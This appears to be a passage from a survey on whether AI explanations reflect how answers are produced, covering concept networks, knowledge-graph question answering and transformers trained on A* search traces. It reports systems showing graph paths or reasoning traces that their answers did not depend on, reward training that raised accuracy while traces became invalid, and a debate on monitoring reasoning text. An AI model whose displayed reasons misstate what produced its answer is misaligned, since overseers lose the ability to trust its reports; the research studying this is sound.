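The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the predictor. This "hard" model treats 0.84 and 0.91 alike, so the scanner can no longer affect the recommendation through the decimals.

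Almudévar and colleagues propose a "minimal" model, which is penalized in training when a concept's value differs from a fixed target that depends only on the true label. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3, so every X-ray with consolidation should receive a value near 3, with or without a scanner mark. The model adds random noise to blur any small remaining differences. A correction then inserts the same value the model would normally have used. The model also works for concepts with more than two values.

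Both remedies restrict the predictor to the listed concepts, so they are vulnerable to Espinosa Zarlenga's objection that the list may be incomplete. Another approach accepts a side channel but lets corrections reach it. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the model estimate how the named and unnamed values vary together. If a user corrects one concept, the expected value of each unnamed variable shifts by:

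(covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If an unnamed variable tends to be high when "consolidation" is high, then raising "consolidation" also raises that variable. This reduces the risk of contradictory combinations. Marcou and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than competing models on tasks with incomplete lists, and that corrections remained effective. However, each correction also changes unnamed variables, and the user cannot check whether those changes were right.

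| Remedy | Extra information | Effect on corrections | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round concepts to yes or no | Removed from the decimals | Each correction inserts a plain yes or no | Lower accuracy with an incomplete list |
| Minimal model | Discouraged by a penalty | Each correction inserts a standard value | Lower accuracy is likely with an incomplete list |
| Side channel with a penalty for errors after full correction | Kept | Correcting everything usually helps; correcting a few concepts may not | The named concepts no longer cover everything the predictor uses |
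| The same, with a penalty for harmful steps | Kept | Harmful steps are rarer and smaller | More complex training, and no guarantee |
| Side channel that responds to corrections | Kept | A correction also updates related unnamed values | The user cannot check those updates |

The choice depends on what people need from the concepts. For sorting bird photographs, an extra 26 points of accuracy may well be worth a partial explanation. If a doctor has to be able to identify every reason for a treatment, the less accurate model may be better, or it may be worth paying experts to extend the list of concepts.

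### The five questions applied to concept networks

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* Correct final answers do not establish this, and even accurate concepts may not. Espinosa Zarlenga recounts work by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), who examined which parts of an image influenced each concept. They found that a network could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. To find out, developers need test images with concept labels, preferably images in which the usual clues do not occur together, such as a healthy lung on a portable scan.

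2. *Does the answer depend on them?* With fixed rules it does, but a side channel can weaken the link. In Espinosa Zarlenga's tests on the 22-concept bird task, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections until he added his penalty. He also trained an ordinary network with the penalty but without teaching it to predict any concepts, and it too became responsive. A response to corrections therefore shows that the concepts have some influence, but not that the rest of the computation goes through them.

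3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* Not if there is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions either when the list is incomplete. There is a difference, however. A model without leakage may miss the reasons why a bird belongs to a species, but its concepts do cover everything its predictor used. In a leaky model, some of what the predictor used is missing from the record.

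4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* Names like "red light" are easy to read, but nobody will check 312 attributes for every bird. Some are also closely related, such as the colours of the breast and the underparts, and in a standard model the user has to correct each one separately. The passenger who corrects "red light" but not "pedestrian" shows how dangerous an incomplete correction can be.

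5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* It does if the program applies the rules each time it answers. If the rules served only as a penalty during training, the network produces the concepts and the answer side by side, and on an unfamiliar image it could report "pedestrian: yes" and still decide to go.

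## Knowledge graphs: does the answer come from the path shown?

A concept network has to work out its symbols from an image and can attach a name to the wrong thing, whereas a knowledge graph already contains its symbols, stored as triples by people or programs. A system that answers a question with such a graph can show the path to its answer, and a reader can look up every link. But even if every link is true, the system may have reached the answer another way.

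Researchers call the task knowledge-graph question answering. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a question about films: which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar? A program could find them in three steps:

1. Start at the award and follow the relation "winner" to the actors.
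2. Follow "worked with" from the actors to the directors.
3. Keep the directors whose "nationality" is American.

For Steven Spielberg, who directed Daniel Day-Lewis in *Lincoln*, the path would be:

Best Actor Oscar → (winner) → Daniel Day-Lewis → (worked with) → Steven Spielberg → (nationality) → United States

A language model could also name Spielberg from memory, because its training texts mention him often. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, since the model stores it in its parameters, or trained weights. A system that displays this path and answers "Spielberg" may have followed the path, or it may have remembered the answer and shown the path alongside it.

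### Attention over paths in small models

Around 2020, systems for such tasks often paired a text network with a separate network for the graph. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested two of them, called RN and MHGRN, on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Both used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). For each answer option, they worked as follows:

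1. A text network turned the question and the option into a list of numbers.
2. The program collected the parts of ConceptNet that concern things mentioned in the question or the option.
3. A graph network turned the paths it found there into a second list of numbers. It gave each path a weight, called attention, and paths with more weight contributed more.
4. A final network combined the two lists into a score, and the option with the highest score became the answer.

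The path with the most attention could then serve as the explanation. In one question, James decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal, and the system has to identify the kind he chose. Its top path was print → (antonym) → handwritten, which looks like a good reason. If the system had to choose among several directors in the Oscar question, it could likewise display the path through Day-Lewis as its explanation.

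Such an explanation is doubtful for two reasons. The first list of numbers reaches the final network without passing through the graph, much like the side channel in a concept model. Attention measures only how much a path's numbers count in the total, so a high weight does not show that the network used the meaning a reader sees in the path.

### Altering every edge of the graph

Raman and colleagues trained each model with the proper graph, froze it, and then altered every edge. If the models relied on the meaning of the facts, accuracy should have fallen to about the level of a model without a graph. There were four simple alterations:

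- swapping relations between randomly chosen edges
- replacing each relation with the one that seemed least plausible there, according to a program trained to score edges
- attaching each edge to an entity that was not a neighbour
- deleting all but ten edges

For the fifth alteration, a program learned by trial and error which implausible relations it could insert while keeping the model's answers accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

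| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA: RN | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: RN | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Implausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges attached elsewhere | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
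| Optimized alteration | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, no alteration changed accuracy much. The models did as well with ten edges as with the whole of ConceptNet, so the facts in the displayed paths can't have made their answers more accurate. Replacing the graph network's entire output with zeros still left accuracy at 64.8% and 66.4%, compared with 62.0% for a model without a graph, so more than half of the apparent benefit remained without any information from the graph. Some of that benefit may have come from training with the extra component.

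On CommonsenseQA, however, all four simple alterations cut accuracy to roughly the level without a graph, or slightly below it, so the models did depend on the original edges there. Only the optimized alteration preserved some of the graph's benefit, just over half (1.8 of 3.5 percentage points for RN and 2.1 of 3.8 for MHGRN). CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet, which may be why the exact facts mattered more.

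Raman and colleagues conclude that these models do not use graphs as people do. The OpenBookQA results support this well. On CommonsenseQA, the optimized alteration supports a narrower claim, because the program was searching for relations that would preserve the model's performance. Its partial success shows that a graph can be nonsense to a reader and still carry signals the model can use, but it does not show that the model made no use of the original relations. On both sets, the question text alone accounted for most of the correct answers.

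The experimenters also sampled 30 test questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the path with the most attention for each answer option. Three people rated whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense on both question sets, but only 0.08 and 0.11 for relevance. Paths from the optimized graph scored 0.35 and 0.20 for making sense, and about as low as the originals for relevance.

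The three raters therefore found little use even in the paths from the unaltered graph. Their ratings are weak evidence, because they agreed only slightly and because most of the paths belonged to wrong options, for which a relevant path may not exist. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanations did poorly on both plausibility, which the ratings measure, and faithfulness, which the altered graphs test.

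### Language models that read or search for paths

In later systems, a large language model writes the answer. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model first plans a route through the graph and then reads the facts along it. The graph is Freebase, which holds about 126 million triples on subjects such as films, sport and government.

1. **Planning:** the model writes up to three sequences of relations that might lead to the answer, such as "winner", then "worked with".
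2. **Retrieval:** an ordinary search program follows each sequence from the entity in the question and collects every matching path.
3. **Answering:** the model reads the question and the paths, and writes an answer with an explanation.

Retrieval guarantees that every path comes from the graph, so the model cannot invent a link at that stage. The last step has no such guarantee, because the model can use the paths, its memory or both. If the plan for the Oscar question stops at the directors, the model also has to decide for itself which of them are American.

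Luo and colleagues measured how much the paths contributed by removing them. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards listing all the right answers and penalizes adding wrong ones. Without paths, F1 fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP, a set of mostly simple questions, and from 56.2 to 33.8 on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. The paths helped, but the model kept about 70% of its score on the first set and 60% on the second. For many questions, the system would therefore show a path beside an answer it could have given without one.

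Irrelevant paths also affected the scores. When the experimenters retrieved paths at random, the score on WebQSP dropped to 35.2, well below the score with no paths, so the model was evidently not answering from memory alone. On ComplexWebQuestions, random paths gave 37.6, slightly above the score with none.

In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model directs the search at each step. The program lists the relations that lead out of the entity in the question, and the model keeps the three most promising. The program then looks up the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps three. After each round, the model checks whether it has enough information to answer. If it doesn't after three rounds, it answers using only what it learned in training.

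Sun and colleagues present the resulting paths as a way to trace and correct errors in the model's reasoning. But in one of their own examples, the model fills a gap in the path from memory. The question is which party is the majority party in the country that contains Canberra, and the graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia. The search finds that Anthony Albanese is prime minister, and the model adds his party. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage over systems that would fail without the relation, and it does improve accuracy. But the graph gives a reader support only for the prime minister's name, not for the party, which is the answer to the question.

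Liu and colleagues describe how a search of this kind could go wrong on the Oscar question. The graph lists 97 winners of the award, and the model keeps three, which loses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some winners appear only as codes, such as m.0f4vbz for Adrien Brody, so the model has no basis for keeping or dropping them. Finally, the model decides from memory which directors are American and wrongly includes Tom Hooper, who is British. The system could then display this path:

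Best Actor Oscar → (winner) → Colin Firth → (worked with) → Tom Hooper

Both links are true, since Hooper directed Firth in *The King's Speech*. The mistake is in the judgement about nationality, which the path doesn't contain, so a reader who checked every displayed fact would find nothing wrong.

### Running the whole question as a query

Compositional Chain-of-Relations, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, has the language model choose relations and leaves the entities to the database. For the Oscar question, the model builds a main chain from "winner" and "worked with". It then notices that "American" is still unresolved and builds a second chain from "nationality" to the United States. The program combines the two into one query in SPARQL, a standard language for searching graphs, and the database runs it:

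final answers = directors reached by the main chain ∩ directors who satisfy the nationality chain

The symbol ∩ means a director must be in both groups. The search carries all 97 winners forward, including those without readable names. Hooper drops out because the graph lists him as British.

The method has two fallbacks. If the model cannot build the second chain, it filters the directors from memory. If it cannot build the main chain either, it answers from the question alone. To measure how often answers rest on the graph, Liu and colleagues introduced the Knowledge Grounded Rate, which gives each answer a weight according to the route that produced it:

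| Route to the answer | Weight | In the Oscar question |
|---|---|---|
| The graph query produces the final answer | 1 | The database returns the American directors |
| The graph gives a partial result and the model completes it | 0.5 | The database returns the directors, and the model decides who is American |
| The model answers without evidence from the graph | 0 | The model names directors from memory |

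The rate is the average weight over all questions, scaled here to 100. On ComplexWebQuestions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, Think-on-Graph scored 30.3, a later agent, Plan-on-Graph, scored 37.1, and Liu and colleagues' method scored 69.1. Their method also gave better answers, with an F1 of 57.8, compared with 41.2 for Think-on-Graph and 42.2 for Plan-on-Graph.

Liu and colleagues designed both the score and the method that does best on it, so the comparison favours what their method was built to do. Giving partial results half weight is also a choice, and it means very different systems can receive the same score. A score of 30 could mean that 30% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 60% came partly from the graph and none entirely. Even for the best method, a score of 69.1 implies that between 31% and 62% of the answers relied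 at least partly on memory.

The labels may also overrate the older agents. On the easier WebQSP questions, Think-on-Graph scored 56.5 and Plan-on-Graph 63.3. These averages are above 50, so some answers must have received full weight. But Sun and colleagues report that in Think-on-Graph the language model always writes the final answer after reading the paths, so full weight cannot always mean that a database produced the answer.

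Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, which for their method is 0.691 × 57.8 = 39.9. The score is a product of two averages, so it doesn't show whether the correct answers were the ones that came from the graph.

In a more direct comparison, the nationality-type chains were switched off and the model filtered the candidates itself. The share of questions with a correct answer fell from 67.0% to 60.3%, so checking conditions in the graph improved the answers as well as the score. One question was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson had played for. The query found eight teams and used the song to select Washington Huskies football. Both older agents made about 30 calls to the language model, fell back on memory, and answered "University of Washington".

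### Changing the facts in the prompt

The Knowledge Grounded Rate records which route an answer took, but measuring it does not involve changing the facts. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) changed the facts given to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

Each of the 125 questions came with a correct query, which identified the triples needed to reach the answer. Canedo calls these triples the answer path. A standard prompt contained 50 triples, about 23 of them on the answer path and the rest true facts about related things. The model was told to use only these facts in a strict version of the prompt, and could also use its own knowledge in a permissive version.

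In one experiment, with four of the models, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. In another, with all six, the unrelated facts replaced everything, including the path. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Answer path kept, other facts replaced | 0.583 | – |
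| All facts replaced | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | – |

Replacing the other triples had practically no effect. This was also true of the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, so they were not using memory to make up for the missing triples. Removing the answer path eliminated most of the graph's benefit. The result suggests that a model could still answer the Oscar question despite dozens of irrelevant facts about football, as long as the prompt linked the award, the actors, the directors and their nationalities.

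With the permissive prompt, however, the models still gave some correct answers when every fact they were given was irrelevant to the question. Canedo found that the score with these facts was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest, so the correct answers almost certainly came from memory. A system that displayed its retrieved facts would have shown these answers beside facts that did not support them.

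The models generally did not flag the wrong facts. That would be a serious problem with a company's private graph, which a model has not seen in training and so cannot correct from memory.

The experiment covers only the two extremes, a complete answer path and no path. It also removed the right evidence and added wrong evidence at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. The substitute facts were unrelated to the question, and facts chosen to mislead the model might have been more harmful.

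Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, made a smaller change by cutting a single link. They prepared five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions and kept the question and its four answer options the same. One of their examples asks which currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris:

- The original graph connects Paris to France and France to the euro.
- The cut graph lacks one of the links needed to reach the euro.
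- A third version adds tempting alternatives, such as the French franc as a former currency.
- A fourth adds entities with many connections, such as Berlin and the EU.
- The last replaces the euro with the franc, so that the graph supports a false answer.

Every question included an option saying there was not enough information, which is the right choice for the cut graph. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, chose it only about 55% of the time. In most of the other cases, it presumably gave an answer that the graph no longer supported. The model did better than the 25% expected from guessing, but having an explicit option to decline should have made the missing information easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use.

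Pham and colleagues then trained a separate component to mark which facts were relevant. This helped when the graph contained an answer, but made the model worse at recognising when the path had been cut. The remaining facts about Paris are still relevant to the question, even though they no longer lead to a currency. Adding a check on whether the facts as a whole were enough to answer the question raised the share of correct refusals to about 68%, although the system then sometimes declined to answer when they were.

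### When the path is true but is not the reason

The role of the path explains how these findings fit together. If a database runs the Oscar query, the list of directors is the query's output. Deleting the fact that Spielberg worked with Day-Lewis then removes Spielberg from the list, unless another path leads to him, regardless of what the language model remembers about him.

In a prompted system, the model reads the path as text along with the question. It can follow the path, ignore it or combine it with memory. A search program may retrieve a true path to Spielberg while the model recalls his name independently. This is the common-cause structure from the amoxicillin example. Checking the facts in the path can't reveal it, because they are true whether or not the model used them.

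How much the answer depends on the path therefore varies from question to question. Canedo's strict prompt discouraged the models from using memory, and many of the questions asked for facts they did not know, so accuracy fell sharply without the path. The small models on OpenBookQA got most of their accuracy from the text and hardly needed the edges. A user could not work out from either result whether a particular answer depended on its path.

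*TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reports a small trial in which a capable model could still answer from memory when the search had missed the necessary facts. A test that marks only the final answer would count this as a success for the graph. The paper proposes checking the retrieved facts first, for instance whether they include the entities in the question and whether a path connects those entities.

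Memory can also decide between paths that fit the question equally well. Luo and colleagues give an example about the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The search returned two paths:

1946 World Series → St. Louis Cardinals → Busch Stadium

1946 World Series → St. Louis Cardinals → Roger Dean Stadium

The two paths have the same relations. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium and explained that it had followed the first path, but it gave no reason for rejecting the second. It probably recalled that Busch Stadium is the Cardinals' regular home, but the displayed path would look the same if it had guessed.

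A path can also influence an answer without being a good reason for it. Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, tested retrieved paths by deleting parts of them and checking whether the answer changed. In one medical question, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because there was too little amniotic fluid, and there was too little fluid because the baby has no kidneys. The system has to say whether doctors would classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. It is a sequence, because each problem causes the next, but the system answered "an association". The path it had retrieved was:

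underdeveloped lungs → (is risk factor for) → persistent high blood pressure in the lungs → (has risk factor) → too little amniotic fluid

These facts have nothing to do with how doctors classify the condition, yet they affected the answer. When the experimenters deleted the middle entity, the system switched to "a sequence", the correct option. It did the same when they deleted only the label "has risk factor". But when they deleted that whole link, it still answered "an association".

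The system would have presented high blood pressure in the lungs to its user as the most important condition for answering the question. This was a fair description of what had influenced the answer, but it was useless as a medical reason, and the influence had apparently pushed the system towards the wrong option. The model also responded erratically to the deletions, which suggests that it was reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than following the path, though random variation in its output may explain part of the erratic response.

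*When to Trust* (2026) uses similar interventions to choose an answer. It disturbs the retrieved paths, collects the alternative answers that result, and favors one that is well supported and stable. This may well improve accuracy, but stability is ambiguous evidence for oversight. A stable answer may have several good paths behind it, or it may come from the model's memory and not depend on the paths.

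### The five questions applied to knowledge graphs

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* They usually do in a graph that people have checked, but errors occur even there. Raman and colleagues found wrong relations in the original graphs, some of which their alterations happened to correct. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues warn that language models now build many graphs by extracting triples from documents, and that they can invent facts or use relations inconsistently. Names also have to reach the model. Wikidata, the graph behind Canedo's questions, stores "award received" as P166. On questions that needed only one link, models did much worse with the two formats that showed such codes in place of names.

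2. *Does the answer depend on them?* A query's result depends on the graph by construction, until the system falls back on memory. For prompted models, dependence also varies by model. When Canedo supplied only wrong facts with the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027, while GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly more than the 0.334 it scored with no facts at all. That comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but GPT-5 evidently set the wrong facts aside in many cases and Haiku did not.

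3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* A path omits whatever the model took from memory, and usually also the entities that the search discarded. Asking the model to list its evidence helps only partly. Canedo's strict prompt required this, and about 10% of the facts that models cited did not match any fact in the prompt, even when the prompt presented them in plain sentences. Making the models cite evidence before answering improved the citations slightly and made the answers slightly worse. A citation that does match only shows that the fact was available to the model.

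4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* A short path with clear names is easy to read, and anyone with access to the graph can correct a triple. If the graph listed Tom Hooper as American, changing that entry would remove him the next time the query ran. A prompted model might not respond so reliably. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event caused another. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they had learned in training, but did little better than a coin toss when it contradicted it. In one case, the premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain helps cacti to grow. These were imaginary premises and not corrections to a graph, and the models had to combine them with remembered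 facts, as they often would after a real correction.

5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* The result of a query follows from the graph, but the graph may be incomplete. An American director whose nationality is missing would silently drop out of the Oscar list. The chosen relations may also fail to match the question. To find Alice's child, Luo and colleagues suggest finding the person Alice is married to and then that person's child. This works in most families, but it could also return the husband's child from an earlier marriage. Their training method makes such plans likely, because it teaches the model the shortest paths between the entity in a question and the known answer, whether or not those paths express what the question asked.

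## Transformers trained on the steps of a search algorithm

Every fact on a knowledge-graph path can be true even when the answer came from somewhere else. Reasoning written in ordinary language raises the same doubt, which is harder to settle because readers may disagree about whether a step is correct. Some researchers have therefore trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to write their steps in the format of a search algorithm called A* ("A-star"). Each step then has one exact meaning, and a program can check it. The researchers also know exactly what the network has learned from, because they start with an untrained one and create all its training data.

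### How A* searches a maze

A* finds a shortest route from a start to a goal. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. Every open cell *n* has a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the number still needed. In a grid, the usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. In each round, A* closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

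In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
S # G
. . .
. # .
```

A trace records each addition to the open list as "create" and each move to the closed list as "close". The column and row of the cell follow, counting from 0 at the top left, and then *g* and *h*, each with a "c" in front. A model might write:

| Step | Meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | Add the start | Valid |
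| close 0 0 c0 c2 | Explore it | Valid |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | Add the cell below | Valid |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | Explore it | Valid |
| create 1 1 c2 c2 | Add the cell to its right (score 4) | Valid |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | Add the cell below (score 6) | Valid |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | Explore the cell with the lower score | Valid |
| create 1 0 c3 c1 | Add the cell above | **Invalid: this cell is a wall** |

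A* would have added the cell on the right instead. The model could still finish with the correct route, "down, right, right, up".

### The models and the checker

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, its A* trace and the route.

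The experimenters trained one model on 500,000 mazes with winding corridors and no loops, and another on 500,000 grids with walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the cells. They tested both on 1,000 new problems of each of five kinds, including cave-like grids, a kind that was in neither training set. A route counted as correct if it reached the goal without crossing a wall, even if it was not the shortest.

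The checker replays a trace while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if any step is garbled, enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not open. It also rejects the trace if the search never reaches the goal or leads to a different route from the one the model gives. The listed errors don't cover the order in which the model explores open cells, so a valid trace is a legal search but apparently not always the one A* would have made.

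### Correct routes after invalid traces

The model trained on loop-free mazes solved 79.9% of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7% of its correct routes came with a valid trace. The model trained on random-wall mazes solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and only 81.1% of its correct routes came with a valid trace.

The second figure, 81.1%, is uncertain. When the experimenters repeated the training from a different random start, they reported 58.9%. But every validity figure in that run is just below the corresponding accuracy figure, so the 58.9% may be a share of all problems rather than of the correct routes. In that case, about 91% of the correct routes had valid traces.

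A further experiment varied the difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 loop-free mazes for which the A* trace was 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long (a token is a word or symbol in the model's vocabulary), then tested it on shorter and longer ones:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct routes | Valid traces among correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
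| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer traces offer more chances for a mistake, and a single mistake makes a trace invalid, but that probably explains only part of the drop. If errors had accumulated at the same rate per token as in the second row, about 80% of the traces in the third row would have been valid. The model's search evidently became less reliable on unfamiliar problems, where a person would have the most reason to check it.

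### Training on traces from other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its correct route but came with the search from an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data never produced a valid trace. The table shows how many problems each model solved:

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Cave-like grids |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, routes only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
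| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall grids, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall grids, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The steps in a swapped trace describe another maze, so the route cannot follow from them. Training on swapped traces still worked far better than training without traces. In a smaller experiment that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy dipped as the swapped share rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. They speculate that the extra tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely.

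Trace length was no better as a sign of effort. In a companion paper, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Valmeekam and colleagues gave the loop-free model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost at once. The model solved five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

### Reinforcement learning improved the routes, not the traces

Developers commonly finish training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward normally depends only on the final answer, not on the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models with one such method, GRPO, on another 10,000 problems.

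The random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of grid, while the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows where the improvement came from:

| Share of all problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct route, valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Correct route, invalid trace | 10.6% | 50.4% |

All of the gain came from routes with invalid traces. By contrast, the loop-free model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while the share of its traces that were valid stayed at about 98%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always degrade traces, but this kind of reward does nothing to keep them valid. The loop-free model with swapped traces had the highest accuracy, at 99.5%, though none of its traces were valid.

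### The case against reading traces as thought

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's usefulness does not come from the meaning a reader finds in it. Several of them extend the argument to commercial reasoning models in a position paper, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). They urge researchers to stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking", because the words encourage false confidence and unproductive research.

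Part of their evidence concerns DeepSeek-R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and the developers retrained it to write more readably. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its answers then became less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of its steps. They also cite their own work on question answering, in which models trained on incorrect steps outperformed models trained on correct ones.

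Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate text can have a readable meaning, but suspect that this is often only because the training data contained human explanations. They make an exception for the commands a model sends to other programs, which must mean something outside the model. When an answer must be trustworthy, they recommend verifying the answer itself. Other researchers have asked developers to keep reasoning text readable so that people can monitor it. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that, by calling this link fragile, these researchers concede how little supports it.

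They cite the experiment by Palod and colleagues as showing that reasoning text makes users accept more wrong answers, but the full reasoning text had no such effect in that experiment.

### Larger models and other tasks

The maze results also look different in a larger model. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on loop-free mazes with traces in structured English. On a related kind of maze with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on routes alone. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces were rarely better than none. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their others, but the results for swapped traces contradict them. The model's earlier training may have included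 maze problems, which makes the comparison less controlled.

School mathematics gives a similar picture. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems in which a program knows which quantities each step needs. Kambhampati is a co-author here too. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on as many as 23:

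| Training data | Correct at 15 operations | Correct at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| No traces | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Swapped traces | 19.9% | 17.4% |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost useless on these problems. Their benefit in small maze models therefore does not hold in general.

The gap between right answers and valid traces reappeared. When the training traces were correct, 0.5% of right answers had an invalid trace at 15 operations, and 31.6% did at 23. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

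### A valid trace and a trace the answer depends on

An invalid trace can still determine the answer. In one of the word problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, the model should add glands and ilea. If it adds manatees and ilea instead, the trace is invalid but the total is correct, because the number of manatees equals the number of glands. The model may have computed its answer from the faulty step.

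Validity compares a trace with the rules of the task, whereas dependence concerns what caused the answer. The two can combine in four ways:

| | Answer depends on the steps | Answer does not depend on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid trace** | The model searches correctly and reads the route off the search | The model writes a correct search but finds the route separately |
| **Invalid trace** | The model uses the wrong quantity and carries the result forward | The model writes a search of another maze and still solves this one |

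The checker can distinguish the rows but not the columns. Distinguishing the columns requires intervening on the steps, which researchers have tried with execution traces of computer code. Valmeekam and colleagues did not try this with their mazes, and Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure whether their traces reflect the computation behind the answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) came closer to such a test, using addition. It compared versions of Olmo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training. In one experiment, an early version and the final version answered 99 and 98 of 100 sums correctly, respectively, without writing any reasoning. The sums used two- or four-digit numbers.

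Dalton then gave both versions written reasoning to continue from. In ten cases, this reasoning had led the early version to a wrong answer, although both versions could do the sum unaided. The early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final version repeated it seven times and recovered in the other three. Stopping a trace two-thirds of the way through and asking for the answer at once was even more disruptive, and the models got only 17% to 22% right.

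These results show that written steps can override an answer the model would otherwise get right, but not how this happens. The supplied reasoning continued right up to the final answer, so the models may have copied a result instead of calculating it from the steps. Dalton leaves this open. Ten sums is also a small sample. Jia and Mu's model usually recovered from a single altered step in school mathematics, so a complete wrong argument may be harder to recover from than one wrong step.

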